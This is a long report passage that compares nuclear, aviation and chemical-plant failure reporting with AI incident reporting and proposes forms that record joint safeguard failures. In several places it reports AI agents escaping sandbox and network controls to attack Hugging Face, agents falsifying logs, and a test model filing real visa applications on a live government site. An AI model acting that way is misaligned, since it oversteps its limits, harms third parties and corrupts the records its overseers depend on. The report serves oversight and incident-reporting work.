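The nuclear reporting rule, *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73 in the Code of Federal Regulations), dates from 1983. As of July 2026, it required operators to report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) any event in which a single cause disabled two independent trains or channels in one safety system, or at least one in each of several systems. This requirement covers the systems that shut down the reactor, remove its remaining heat, control radioactive releases or limit the consequences of an accident.

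The Surry plant in Virginia reported such a case in 2022. During planned maintenance, staff had fitted the wrong variant of fan belt in both trains that cool a room of emergency electrical equipment, and the belts later failed. The report links both failures to this one mistake, a connection that separate records for the two trains would not have shown.

A second trigger covers a single cause that *could have* stopped trains or channels in different systems from working. When the NRC proposed it, commenters objected that operators would have to screen every failure of a single component and send in many reports with little bearing on safety. The NRC kept the trigger but modified it to reduce the burden, as it explained in the Federal Register (2000). The current rule exempts normal wear and any shared dependency that is "a natural or expected consequence of the approved plant design". Part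 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a newer set of reactor rules, has a similar trigger and the same exemption for expected dependencies.

The written report is due within 60 days of discovery. (A separate rule covers urgent notifications, some of them due within an hour.) Among other things, it has to include:

- the cause of each equipment failure or human error, if known
- how each failed component failed, and its manufacturer and model number
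- how somebody discovered each failure
- which safety systems responded, and whether they did so automatically
- earlier similar events at the same plant, if the operator knows of any
- the availability of other equipment that could have done the same job

The AI laws have no equivalent of the last item. It tells the regulator whether a plant that lost two safeguards had any left.

Recording how each system responded is also important, because one safeguard can hide another's failure. On 22 February 1983 the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem plant in New Jersey because neither of its two circuit breakers opened, although either one would have been enough. An operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff did not realise that the automatic system had failed. Investigators found this failure in the plant's records only after both breakers failed again three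 days later. In 1984 the NRC required plants of this type to add backup equipment that did not depend on the automatic shutdown system. It had debated such a requirement for years, so Salem was not the only reason, but the joint failures there clearly influenced the design.

The reporting rule has a gap similar to the one in the AIID's near-harm rule. The requirement to report lost safety functions does not cover the failure of one component if redundant equipment in the same system was available. If one pump fails and an identical pump is ready to run, the operator may not have to report anything. Estimating how often pumps fail together would require records of those single failures as well.

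### How an event becomes a count

Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause failures for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Many of these failures come from sources other than event reports. The laboratory's *CCF Parameter Estimates* explains that analysts search two collections of equipment failure reports as well as the event reports, then code each event in several ways.

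The *cause* is the reason the equipment failed. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. These groups can be hard to apply because a failure may fit more than one. Surry's belts, for example, could go under "design", which includes the installation of an incorrect component, or under "human", which includes inadequate maintenance.

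The *coupling factor* is the reason the cause affected more than one component. Two pumps might share a design, a maintenance procedure or a damp room. In the furniture shop, the cause was the software fault that set the wrong "verified" mark, and the coupling factor was that all three layers relied on the mark. The shop could address the cause by fixing the fault, or the coupling factor by making the filter check identities independently of the mark. The second repair would also protect against later wrong marks.

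The *degree of impairment* is how badly each component was affected. The usual values are 1 for complete failure, 0.5 for degraded, 0.1 for incipient and 0 for working. Analysts treat these values roughly as the chance that the component would have failed if the plant had needed it.

An *impact vector* combines these judgements. For two components, it lists the probabilities that the event amounted to no failures, one failure or two failures. Adding up the vectors of many events gives *n*₁ and *n*₂, the numbers of events in which exactly one and exactly two components failed.

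Suppose several plants each have a pair of emergency generators, and their records contain 39 cases:

| Case | Added to *n*₁ | Added to *n*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 36 cases in which one generator fails and the other is fine | 36 | 0 |
| Contaminated fuel stops both generators | 0 | 1 |
| Contaminated fuel stops one and leaves the other degraded | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both fail in the same week, with an even chance that the causes are unrelated | 1 | 0.5 |
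| Total | 37.5 | 2 |

In the third case, the degraded generator has a 0.5 chance of counting as failed, so the vector is (0, 0.5, 0.5). In the fourth, the two failures have a 0.5 chance of being one shared event and a 0.5 chance of being two separate single failures, which add 2 × 0.5 = 1 to *n*₁.

The *alpha factor* α₂ is the share of failure events that involve both components:

α₂ = *n*₂ ÷ (*n*₁ + *n*₂) = 2 ÷ 39.5, or about 0.05

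The beta factor is calculated from the number of failed components instead of the number of events. Each shared event involves two failed components, so the beta factor is 2*n*₂ ÷ (*n*₁ + 2*n*₂) = 4 ÷ 41.5, or about 0.10. If each generator fails on 1 in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail on 1 in 10,000 demands. With this beta factor, both will fail on about 1 in 1,000.

The alpha factor does not require a count of demands, because it compares failures only with other failures. The figure of 1 in 100 accounts for demands separately. But the calculation depends heavily on the 36 unremarkable cases in the first row. If the database had omitted them, α₂ would have been 2 ÷ 3.5, or 0.57.

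The estimate of α₂ also depends on the analyst, whose judgement of two of the 39 cases can change it almost threefold. An analyst who judged the degraded generator to be barely affected (0.1) and the fourth case to be a coincidence would get about 0.03, while one who counted both cases as full joint failures would get 0.08.

### Fewer failures, less data

Ma and colleagues report the number of common-cause events in the NRC's database over 24 years. In a complete event, every component in the group failed.

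| Period | All common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The whole group failed in only 69 of the 405 events, so a database that recorded only such failures would have missed the other 83%.

The yearly number fell by about 90%. The United States closed only a few reactors in that time, so closures cannot explain much of the fall. Better maintenance and design probably explain some of it, though the counts alone cannot rule out a change in reporting. Either way, Ma and colleagues expect the estimates to become harder to make, and think they may need a new method.

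Adding older data would not solve the problem, because many of the added events would describe plants as they used to be. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2010 Update* (2012) used data starting from 1997 because failures had been much more common between 1980 and 1996. Later updates use a moving 15-year window.

With so few events, analysts combine the counts for one kind of equipment with a starting estimate, or *prior*, from a broader collection. For years they used one prior for all kinds of equipment, until Idaho National Laboratory found that the kinds differed too much and made separate priors. This lowered the final estimates for pumps and generators by about 10% to 70% and roughly doubled those for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water. The NRC and the laboratory now prefer the new estimates for their risk models.

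Plant owners have also disputed how the NRC uses these numbers. After a failure at a plant, the NRC estimates how much the risk of an accident rose. That estimate depends on how likely similar equipment was to fail too. Owners objected that the ordinary alpha factor mixes all causes together. They argued that if heat disabled a pump, the chance of a careless technician disabling the next one should not count.

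The laboratory responded by calculating a separate alpha factor for each group of causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α₂ is 0.011 overall but 0.035 when the cause is environmental, so separating the causes can raise or lower the estimate. But the cause groups are often a poor match for the mistakes the NRC is assessing, and each group mixes different kinds of equipment. Ma and colleagues consider these estimates more uncertain than those for individual kinds of equipment.

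Outsiders cannot easily judge such disputes. In a notice, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2020) listed a meeting with one group of plant owners about common-cause analysis as closed and described the plants' events as proprietary.

### Sharing failures between countries

Most countries have too few common-cause failures to learn much from their own data. Johanson, Rasmuson and colleagues (2004) write in *General Insights from the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* that countries record failures using different criteria and interpret events differently, which is a serious obstacle to combining their records.

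The ICDE project tries to solve this with common coding rules. According to ICDE's *Project introduction* (2023), an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency committee approved the project in 1997, and the project's ninth term runs until the end of 2026. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* defines an event as two or more components being impaired over a relevant period as a direct result of a shared cause. An impairment counts even if the components did not fail completely or were not needed at the time.

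Agreeing on the coding rules has taken a long time. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) General Coding Guidelines* (2011) updated a 2004 version, and the agency issued another update in April 2026. It also has separate guidelines for each type of component. Countries share event data on condition of confidentiality, so ICDE publishes some reports but keeps its working material behind a password.

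### How European aviation scores its barriers

European aviation authorities have used the European Risk Classification Scheme, set out in a 2020 EU regulation, since 2023. An assessor first decides what the worst likely accident would have been, then how close the event came to it.

The second step uses seven barriers. They begin with the design of aircraft and equipment and continue through planning, procedures, human awareness, warning systems and late recovery. The last barrier covers whatever limits the harm once an event has happened, including what the regulation calls "providence", or luck. The assessor gives each barrier one of six states:

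- stopped the accident
- remaining, known
- remaining, assumed
- failed, known
- failed, assumed
- not applicable

Suppose an air traffic controller does not notice that two airliners are on crossing paths. A collision warning sounds in both cockpits, and one crew climbs while the other descends, as instructed. The assessor would record that human awareness had failed and that the warning system had stopped the accident. If the pilots might also have seen each other in time, the assessor would record late recovery as "remaining, assumed".

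Each barrier has a fixed weight. The assessor adds up the weights of the barriers that stopped the accident or remained, and converts the total into a score from 0, when no barrier was left, to 9. The score and the severity of the possible accident determine the event's place on a risk matrix.

No AI database records partial and joint failures in this form. It separates what investigators know from what they assume, and it includes cases where luck was the last safeguard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses the scores in its annual reviews to compare types of accident, so an event without injuries can still affect its priorities.

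But adding up weights doesn't account for dependence between safeguards. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided over Brazil, and all 154 people on the airliner died. The business jet's transponder, which broadcasts an aircraft's position and height, had stopped transmitting. Controllers therefore lost reliable information about the jet's height, and the collision warning systems could not work. An assessor of a similar near-collision who didn't know about the transponder might list the warning system as "remaining, assumed" and score the event as much safer than it was.

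The scores also depend on judgement, and airlines may still use their own methods, which the authorities must then translate into the European scheme.

### What people report in confidence

Flight recorders and radar can show what an aircraft did, but often only the crew know why. The United States has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, not the aviation regulator, runs the system and removes names before sharing reports. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days.

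The aviation reporting system was created partly because of a missed warning. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

Confidential reports could similarly have revealed the shop's wrong mark in March, when an employee noticed it, or the reasoning of OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June. They are much less useful for measuring how common a problem is because, as NASA warns users, people choose what to report. Waiving penalties also encourages people to report their own mistakes more readily than equipment faults, for which nobody would have punished them.

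### Counting demands at chemical plants

In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Workers had overfilled a tower while starting it up, and its level instruments had failed to show the danger. The US Chemical Safety Board found that most earlier start-ups of the tower had produced abnormally high pressures or liquid levels, and that BP had not investigated these as near misses. The Board recommended a common set of safety indicators for the industry.

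In 2010, the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, which sorts process safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count leaks and other releases, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Tier 3 counts challenges to a plant's safety systems, including demands on them. Tier 4 measures management and routine work, such as whether staff finish inspections on time.

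A Tier 3 demand happens when, for example, rising pressure opens a relief valve or an automatic system shuts down a reactor vessel. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, also counts a relief valve that fails to open when the pressure reaches its trigger point, but it does not count a planned test. This definition is close to that of a demand in the furniture shop.

Engineers can use these counts to correct their estimates. Suppose they expect one demand on a shutdown system every ten years, and the system fails on 1 demand in 100. They would expect one failure in 1,000 years. If the plant's log shows a demand every year, the correct figure is one failure in 100 years, even though the system still fails on 1 demand in 100. IEC 61511, an international standard for such systems, requires operators to compare actual demand and failure rates with the rates they assumed.

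To calculate a safety system's failure rate, a plant has to record how often the system failed as well as the number of demands, or times it had to work. When the first layer works, the next one goes untested, as in a stack of AI safeguards. Chemical plants and reactors partly solve this by testing backup equipment on a schedule, so they know how many times it has had to work.

Tier 3 figures are also hard to compare, because a plant with more safety systems or more cautious trigger points may count more demands and still be safer. The American Petroleum Institute intends Tier 3 mainly for a company's own use, so far less Tier 3 data is public than data from Tiers 1 and 2. Texas City is a good reason to count demands, but it does not show that counting them has since prevented an accident.

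### What carries over to AI

The nuclear alpha factor would suit AI incident databases poorly. It works best for similar components, such as two pumps of the same type, where it does not matter which one failed. An output filter and a human reviewer are not interchangeable. A count of events in which "one of two" failed would not show which one needed replacing, so developers need the full two-by-two table.

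Applying nuclear plants' figures for shared failures to AI safeguards could produce large errors. The alpha factor for motor-driven pumps corresponds to a beta factor (the fraction of a component's failures that are shared) of about 0.02. For the two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions in Yang's study, the equivalent figure is above 0.4 if all their excess joint misses count as shared. On that assumption, a designer who used the pumps' figure for the judges would underestimate their shared failures by a factor of about twenty.

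Even within the nuclear industry, such figures are hard to apply outside the setting they came from. Ma and colleagues note that the NRC's estimates come from equipment at single reactors. There is concern that these estimates would exaggerate the dependence between equipment at two neighbouring reactors, and the laboratory plans a separate study. Two AI developers with different models, tools and staff probably have less in common than two reactors on one site.

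AI safeguards also change too quickly to study over a 15-year window. A developer may replace its model, filter and standing instructions several times a year, and each replacement could change how they fail together. But a developer can run 10,000 test requests in an afternoon, whereas reactor operators had only 13 common-cause events to study in four years. A developer could therefore measure the dependence between safeguards again for each version, provided its records identified which version answered each request.

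An adversary is harder to deal with than an accident, such as debris blocking two neighbouring pumps, because an attacker or a capable agent can search for a request that beats two safeguards and then use it again. Past failure rates cannot predict what such a search will find. Alotaibi and Ahmed's combined safeguards let through more attacks than expected from their separate results, and about 700 OpenAI agents used what a few had discovered. Nuclear regulators define the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand and test its guards in mock attacks, rather than estimating sabotage from failure counts. AI developers similarly need hostile testing alongside their records.

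Nuclear engineers have not yet solved the problem for software. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could give failure rates for digital control systems. Ma and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In the first, redundant programs fail together for the same reason, as two AI filters built on one model might. In the second, a single digital failure affects several pieces of equipment that depend on it, much as OpenAI's package service affected both network controls and the separation between runs. They recommend including the second kind in the risk model as a known connection instead of estimating it from past events. AI developers could do this now, because it requires a map of what each safeguard relies on but no history of failures.

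The single-cause trigger would also work for AI. It would cover the expired certificate on the day somebody found it, and the shop's wrong mark before any impostor wrote in. But AI incident databases should not adopt its exemption for expected dependencies. The NRC reviews a plant's design before the operator can use that exemption. No regulator had reviewed OpenAI's sandbox, and the company could have called the package service an expected dependency.

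The requirement to report what other equipment was available can also be met without statistics, and aviation's distinction between "known" and "assumed" would suit such reports well. After the July intrusion, OpenAI could have listed its automatic reviewer as switched off and the human response as untested. Investigators could then have seen how much of the remaining protection was only assumed to work.

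Demand counts should be easier to collect for AI than for relief valves, since a filter can log every check it makes. But the log is useful only if the system under test cannot alter it. Unlike valves, AI systems can falsify records, as some of OpenAI's agents did.

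## A reporting requirement that records which safeguards failed together

To show which safeguards fail together, companies would have to report after certain events on the state of every safeguard, including those that worked. They would also have to report at regular intervals how often each safeguard had to act. Current AI laws don't fully require either report. Some parts of this requirement appear in published proposals. The others, marked in the table of fields below, are inferences from the gaps in the databases and laws.

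US officials are already working on new reporting rules. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but that form failed to load, so it found the real one. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process.

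### When a company would have to report

A company would file a report when either of these things happened:

- Two or more safeguards failed on the same demand.
- One safeguard failed and at most one working safeguard was left to stop the harm.

It would not matter whether anyone was hurt, or whether the event happened in a released product or in the developer's own offices.

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant writes out an address and the filter blocks the draft. The shop only adds the event to its periodic count, because the employee could still have caught the address if the filter had missed it. If the filter misses the address too, the shop files a report, even if the employee catches it. If the employee is on holiday and nobody has replaced her, the shop files a report whenever the assistant fails, because only the filter is left. With all three layers working, 1,000 dishonest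 requests would lead to about 10 reports if the layers fail independently, and about 27 if some accounts are wrongly marked "verified".

Other proposals also cover events that caused no harm. In *AI Incidents: Key Components for a Mandatory Reporting Regime* (2025), Dixon and Frase of CSET recommend mandatory reports of near misses, which they define to include intercepted harm. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, makes the same recommendation and adds events during training, testing and internal use. According to the brief, California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

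Tying the trigger to the number of failed safeguards is an inference from the two-by-two table. Under this trigger, OpenAI would probably have had to report the events of 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because its agents had by then got past both the separation between runs and the network controls.

The trigger should also cover a fault that disables two safeguards before either is needed, as the American nuclear rule does. Deliberate tests need different treatment, because a developer that attacks its own safeguards expects some to fail. It could report only the number of those failures, and file a form only when a safeguard meant to contain the test failed, such as its isolation from the internet.

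Developers could try to avoid triggering the reporting requirement by relabelling their safeguards after an event. They might claim that the broken safeguard was never meant as one, or that some other feature was an extra safeguard in reserve. One remedy is for developers to register their safeguards in advance, stating what each should stop and what it relies on, and to record the date of every change. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would similarly have AI providers define in advance which events count as incidents.

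The trigger's two conditions would make the register harder to game. A developer that registered very few safeguards would seldom have two fail, but it would often have only one left. Padding the list would nearly always leave more than one working, but it would also add safeguards that could fail. A developer could still register a trivial safeguard that never fails, so someone independent would have to review the list.

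### What the report would contain

CSET's list of components for a mandatory report includes "existing safeguards and policies", which is close to what researchers need to study joint failure, but the list has no separate entry for what each safeguard did. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields for incident databases, with new ones for causes and severity but none for safeguards.

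A report could give each safeguard one of six states:

- *Absent*: the company had registered it but never put it in place.
- *Switched off*: somebody had disabled it.
- *Held*: it faced the demand and stopped it.
- *Failed*: it faced the demand and did not stop it.
- *Not reached*: the event ended before the safeguard had to act.
- *Unknown*: the company cannot tell.

Without these distinctions, an analyst might count a switched-off filter as a failure and an unreached firewall as a success.

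*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that reporters mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. The "unknown" option is there so that reporters do not have to guess. The paper also recommends that the receiving body number each initial report so that it can link later updates to that report.

| Field | Gap it would fill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
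| Safeguards in place | News stories and the US state forms seldom list them | CSET |
| State of each safeguard | A label such as "monitoring" hides what worked and what failed | Inference |
| Evidence for each state | Readers cannot tell facts from guesses | Ezell and colleagues' component logs; Sidhu and colleagues' "known, estimated or unknown" |
| Order of failure | A later safeguard may never have faced the demand | Ezell and colleagues' time-stamped logs; the EU Code's "chain of events" |
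| What finally stopped the event | Luck can look like a working safeguard | Inference, though CSET wants near-miss reports to reveal what prevented harm |
| Anything the safeguards shared | One cause can look like several separate faults | Inference from nuclear coding |
| Versions of the model and safeguards | A replacement may fail in different ways | Ezell and colleagues for the model and system; inference for each safeguard |
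| Initial, follow-up or final report | Causes often emerge weeks later | Sidhu and colleagues |

The form would also need some open text, so that the shop could explain a fault that no designer of the form had imagined. CSET's *AI Incident Collection* compares two kinds of report that the US Treasury's financial-crime office collects, one that is easy to analyse and another that adds open text, which makes it messier but much better at catching new problems. Researchers could still use the fixed states to count joint failures.

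Most of these events would harm nobody, so companies could have 60 days to report them, as nuclear operators do. They would also have to update the report if they learned more, which the state laws allow but don't require.

### A completed form

Suppose the shop's near miss happens on 11 March. A man posing as a customer asks where her sofa went. The assistant drafts a reply with her address and the filter passes it. The employee happens to know the customer, sees that the email came from somebody else's account and stops the reply. The shop might fill in the form like this:

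| Safeguard | State | Order | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training to withhold addresses | Failed | 1 | Known: the draft contains the address |
| Output filter | Failed | 2 | Known: its log shows that it passed the draft |
| Employee's review | Held | 3 | Known: she rejected the draft and wrote down why |
| Hiding of addresses in drafts | Switched off | – | Known: a manager changed the setting on 2 February |
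| Code sent to the customer's phone | Absent | – | Known: the shop registered it but never installed it |
| Email provider's outgoing scan | Not reached | – | Known: no reply left the shop |
| Model developer's misuse monitoring | Unknown | – | The shop has asked the developer |

- *What stopped the event:* The employee knew the customer. The shop's instructions told her to trust the "verified" mark.
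- *Shared element:* The model, the filter and the employee's instructions all relied on the mark.
- *Versions:* Assistant model of 20 January, filter 2.3.
- *Stage:* Initial report. The shop will update it when the developer replies.

With this form, the shop would have identified the common cause in March, two months before the leak that put the customer in danger. The form also shows why the shop should not count on the employee's review next time, even though it was the only safeguard that worked. She knew the customer, and an employee who did not would probably have approved the draft.

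Coding a form requires judgement. Somebody could reasonably object that the review procedure failed and that luck stopped the reply. Separate fields for the state and for what stopped the event preserve both facts, but the coder still has to decide which state to enter. A second coder could fill in a sample of forms from the same evidence, without seeing the first coder's answers. If the two often disagreed, the regulator would know that the definitions needed revising.

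### Counting the demands

Forms filed only for failures cannot show whether safeguards fail together unusually often. Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents combines how readily people report them, how widely people use the system and how often each use does harm. A developer would therefore also report, perhaps every three months, how many demands each stack of safeguards faced and how many ended in each combination of safeguard states. California already requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries, which could include these counts.

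*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) supports part of this idea. It favours regular reports on the models that developers use internally, with more detail for regulators or trusted evaluators than for the public. This report infers the need for demand counts from the two-by-two table and from chemical plants' records.

Counting demands is harder than counting how often a filter ran. The shop's log may record that the filter checked a million drafts, but not how many of them would have sent an address to an impostor. To estimate that, the shop would have to examine a random sample of the drafts that nothing blocked. If reviewers found no dangerous draft among 1,000, the true share could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 in a million. Planting known dangerous requests among ordinary ones is often easier, because the company knows exactly how many demands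 it has created.

If a later safeguard receives only the requests that an earlier one lets through, the company would also report how the later one performed in background tests on a random sample of requests the earlier one blocked.

Repeated failures need a counting rule too. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether recurrences of one failure count as one incident or many. For joint failures, a sensible rule would be to file one form for each way past the safeguards and record on it how many times anyone used that way. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would then appear on one form.

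This requirement works only if the logs still exist. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took so long to discover their models' breaches that thirty days of storage would often have been too short, though six months would have covered all three cases. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing logs for longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents help with financial decisions or can use people's accounts. Sidhu and colleagues want logs in which any unauthorised change can be detected, which matters more now that agents have falsified some logs.

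Storing data for a long time also threatens privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes identify people even in data from which a company has removed names. A company could reduce the risk by keeping the full content only for failures and the random sample, and just the safeguards' verdicts for all other requests.

### What 50 reports would show

In world 1, two poor safeguards each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 demands, independently of each other. In world 2, two good safeguards each fail on only 190, but 100 of those failures happen together. Suppose both safeguards check every request. With only two layers, every failure leaves at most one, so every failure is reportable. A regulator draws 50 of the reports at random and would typically find something like this:

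| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reportable events in 10,000 demands | 1,900 | 280 |
| Sampled reports: only A failed | 24 | 16 |
| Sampled reports: only B failed | 23 | 16 |
| Sampled reports: both failed | 3 | 18 |
| Estimated joint failures in total | 114 | 101 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | 101 | 3.6 |
| Ratio of estimated to expected | 1.1 | 28 |

The regulator gets the totals by multiplying the sampled counts by 38 in world 1 (1,900 ÷ 50) and by 5.6 in world 2 (280 ÷ 50). The counts would vary somewhat by chance, but fifty forms are enough to tell these two worlds apart. About 98% of samples from world 1 would have at most 6 joint failures, which gives a ratio of about 2, while about 98% of samples from world 2 would have at least 12, which gives a ratio of about 22.

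This result depends on the demand count. Suppose world 2's 280 failures had come from 361 demands instead of 10,000. Each safeguard would still have failed 190 times, and independence would predict exactly 190 × 190 ÷ 361 = 100 joint failures. The same 50 forms could therefore come from reliable safeguards that share a serious weakness or from very unreliable safeguards that fail independently.

Disagreements between coders would matter less in world 2 than in world 1. If a second coder reclassified 4 of world 2's 18 joint failures as single failures, the ratio would fall from 28 to about 24. If the coder found 3 extra joint failures in world 1, the ratio there would rise from 1.1 to about 2, which a regulator might mistake for mild dependence.

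Undetected failures are a more serious problem. If nobody noticed 80 of world 2's 100 joint failures, the ratio would still be about 16, because so few joint failures would be expected if the safeguards failed independently. If nobody noticed any of them, the ratio would be zero. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The figure does not include incidents that nobody reported.

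A duty to report failures also gives companies a reason not to look for them. Requiring sampling and planted tests even when nothing seems wrong would weaken that incentive. An outside auditor could plant some of the test requests without warning the staff. A developer that reported no failures after millions of demands on its safeguards would attract attention.

Records of which safeguards failed together would not show whether the cause was a shared flaw or a hard request, so the forms should also record the type of request. The results would apply only to the versions and attacks in the sample, and a new jailbreak could make the previous quarter's ratio useless within a day.

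### Lawsuits, attackers and paperwork

A completed form would be useful to a plaintiff's lawyer, because it lists what failed, what the company had switched off and what it knew. Several proposals therefore include legal protection for companies that report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in its reporting scheme. GovAI recommends piloting such "safe harbor" arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.

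The scope of the protection matters. Suppose the shop had filed its March form, left the mark unrepaired and leaked the address in May. Immunity for the leak would deny the customer compensation for a harm the shop could have prevented. A narrower rule would stop her lawyers from using the form as evidence but let them demand the shop's original logs. The narrower rule seems better, although companies would be less candid under it than under full immunity. McGregor argues that aviation's reporting works because people see a first failure as an opportunity to learn. This is a good reason to protect the shop when it reports the first failure, but it only weakly supports immunity for the later leak.

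Protection should also depend on whether developers fix the failures they report. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls for clearer links between reports and measures that reduce the risk. GovAI's brief proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix failures and have someone check that they fixed them.

The forms would also be useful to attackers, especially the field that lists what the safeguards share. Keeping the forms confidential and publishing only totals would reduce this risk. For each pair of safeguard types, the regulator could publish how often both were called on, how often both failed, and how many joint failures would be expected if they failed independently. These figures would be enough to show dependence without revealing how to exploit it. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the regulator might have to combine several years of data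 to prevent companies from being identified. The regulator's archive would still attract attackers, so developers could keep the most sensitive details on their own premises for inspectors to read.

Secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the coding. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers a partial remedy by recommending that developers include the strongest arguments against their own safety conclusions in their reports to regulators. Independent auditors would also need to check the public totals by comparing a sample of forms with the logs and the register of safeguards.

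The strongest practical objection is the number of reports. World 1 would produce 1,900 reports from 10,000 demands, and a busy service can face that many demands in an hour. Dixon and Frase support reporting near misses but warn that adding general issues and risks could inundate the system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also warns about overloading regulators.

Sampling would solve most of this problem. A company would file a form for every event that got past all its safeguards and for a random sample of the others, perhaps 50 a quarter for each stack. The regulator would choose the sample, because a company might pick its most flattering cases. If each form took two hours, the sample for one stack would take 100 hours a quarter. A frontier developer could easily spare the time, but the furniture shop could not, so filing should be voluntary for small companies.

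Exempting small companies would leave a large gap. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. It also describes a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. A rule that covered only frontier developers would miss failures in most of these systems. The suppliers of widely used filters and agent software could report for many small customers, but they often would not know what other safeguards those customers had.

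### Regulator, confidential channel or investigators

| | Mandatory filing to a regulator | Confidential voluntary reporting | Independent investigation body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it collects best | Demand counts and comparable forms | Staff members' doubts, mistakes and reasons | The detailed causes of a few serious events |
| Can it measure dependence? | Yes, if the counts are sound | No, because people choose what to report | No, because it studies too few events |
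| Main weakness | Companies may write as little as possible | Staying silent costs nothing | It needs access, money and experts |

Voluntary reporting has had some success with AI. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), a personal commentary, describes how agents given an impossible task by the testing firm Trajectory Labs attacked the live website of the research group Epoch AI, looking for answers that did not exist. Both organisations published accounts although no law required it, and Trajectory's included a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Neely thinks both were more open because each was certain the other would publish. When safeguards fail together inside a single laboratory, there is no second organisation that might publish its own account.

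The large developers also share information among themselves. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement between firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, but notes that details of how they use it are unclear. The firms might well use the agreement to warn each other about a common cause of failures, but outsiders cannot rely on it for data.

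For serious events, CSET proposes an independent agency similar to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. The agency could identify safeguards that were in place but did not prevent the harm. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good argument for making it independent, because OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into its own failure. The agency would need people who understand AI systems, but Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack that expertise.

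The routes work best together, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and public reports. If a government could adopt only one route, mandatory filing would be best for studying joint failure, because only it could routinely record when safeguards succeeded as well as when they failed. Investigators could then examine the cases in which the forms suggested a common cause.

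### What the databases could add now

The AIID and the AIM could start recording safeguards without a new law. The AIID could add a classification scheme that records each safeguard its sources mention, using the same six states and a quotation as evidence. One of its schemes already has a similar field, "Harm nearly missed?" For that field, the AI Incident Database lists 41 incidents with harm, 15 near misses and 44 for which the answer was unclear. Labels for safeguards would probably have even more unknowns, since reporters seldom learn which safeguards a company had in place.

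Annotators could start with incidents that companies have described in detail. For incident 1604, they could attach OpenAI's technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation, then record that the network controls and the separation between runs both depended on the package service. A few dozen such entries would give researchers a searchable list of common causes to test for.

The AIM could instruct its language models to record any safeguards an article mentions and to write "not stated" if the article mentions none. It could also link entries about the same event, so that five records of one escape are not mistaken for five joint failures. When the OECD opens its submission form, an optional question about which safeguards failed and which held would fit within its reporting framework.

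With these additions, both databases could publish a lower bound on the number of incidents in which public sources name at least two failed safeguards. They could not turn that number into a rate, because companies hold the demand counts.
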